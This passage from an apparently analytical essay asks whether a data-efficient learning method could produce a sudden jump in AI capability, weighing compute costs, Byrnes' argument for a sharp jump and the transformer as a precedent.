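If the new method used k times as much computing per token, the jump would be smaller, equivalent to only M/k times as much computing. A sudden jump at the frontier would therefore require M to be well above k. Known methods have low M/k ratios. Slowrun's entrants increased their computing by a far larger factor than their data efficiency, so a company already using all its chips would have been worse off copying them.

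A method that needed as little data as a person does might let many more organizations train large models. Training a model with five trillion parameters on 200 million tokens, about what Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood, would take 6 × 10^21 operations. That is about 80,000 times fewer than the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, and would cost about $20,000 at the price Magic reports for its own training. Even if the new method needed a thousand times more work per token, many companies and universities could afford it. The leading developers keep their position largely by having more chips, and this advantage would shrink if the method became public.

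Byrnes expects a particularly sharp jump for another reason. He thinks the history of language models shows that once researchers have the right basic design, they quickly get close to its best performance. A new algorithm would then work very well soon after it first worked at all. In his view, it would also need so little data and computing that researchers could test changes much faster than they do now. He admits that this evidence is weak, and Magic's result weakens it further, because many improvements to the transformer apparently remained after almost a decade of work.

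The transformer is the best precedent for a sudden gain. Its 77-fold advantage at 2017 budgets equals about 2.7 years of growth in computing at the current rate. Its full value became clear only as developers scaled it up. A new learning method would probably also need testing at increasing sizes before a company used it for its largest training run, although automated researchers and existing data centres could shorten this testing.

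The gain in ability from a jump in sample efficiency also depends on the subject. It would be largest where the relevant text already exists or a program can check the answers, and smallest where progress depends on unrecorded work or new experiments.
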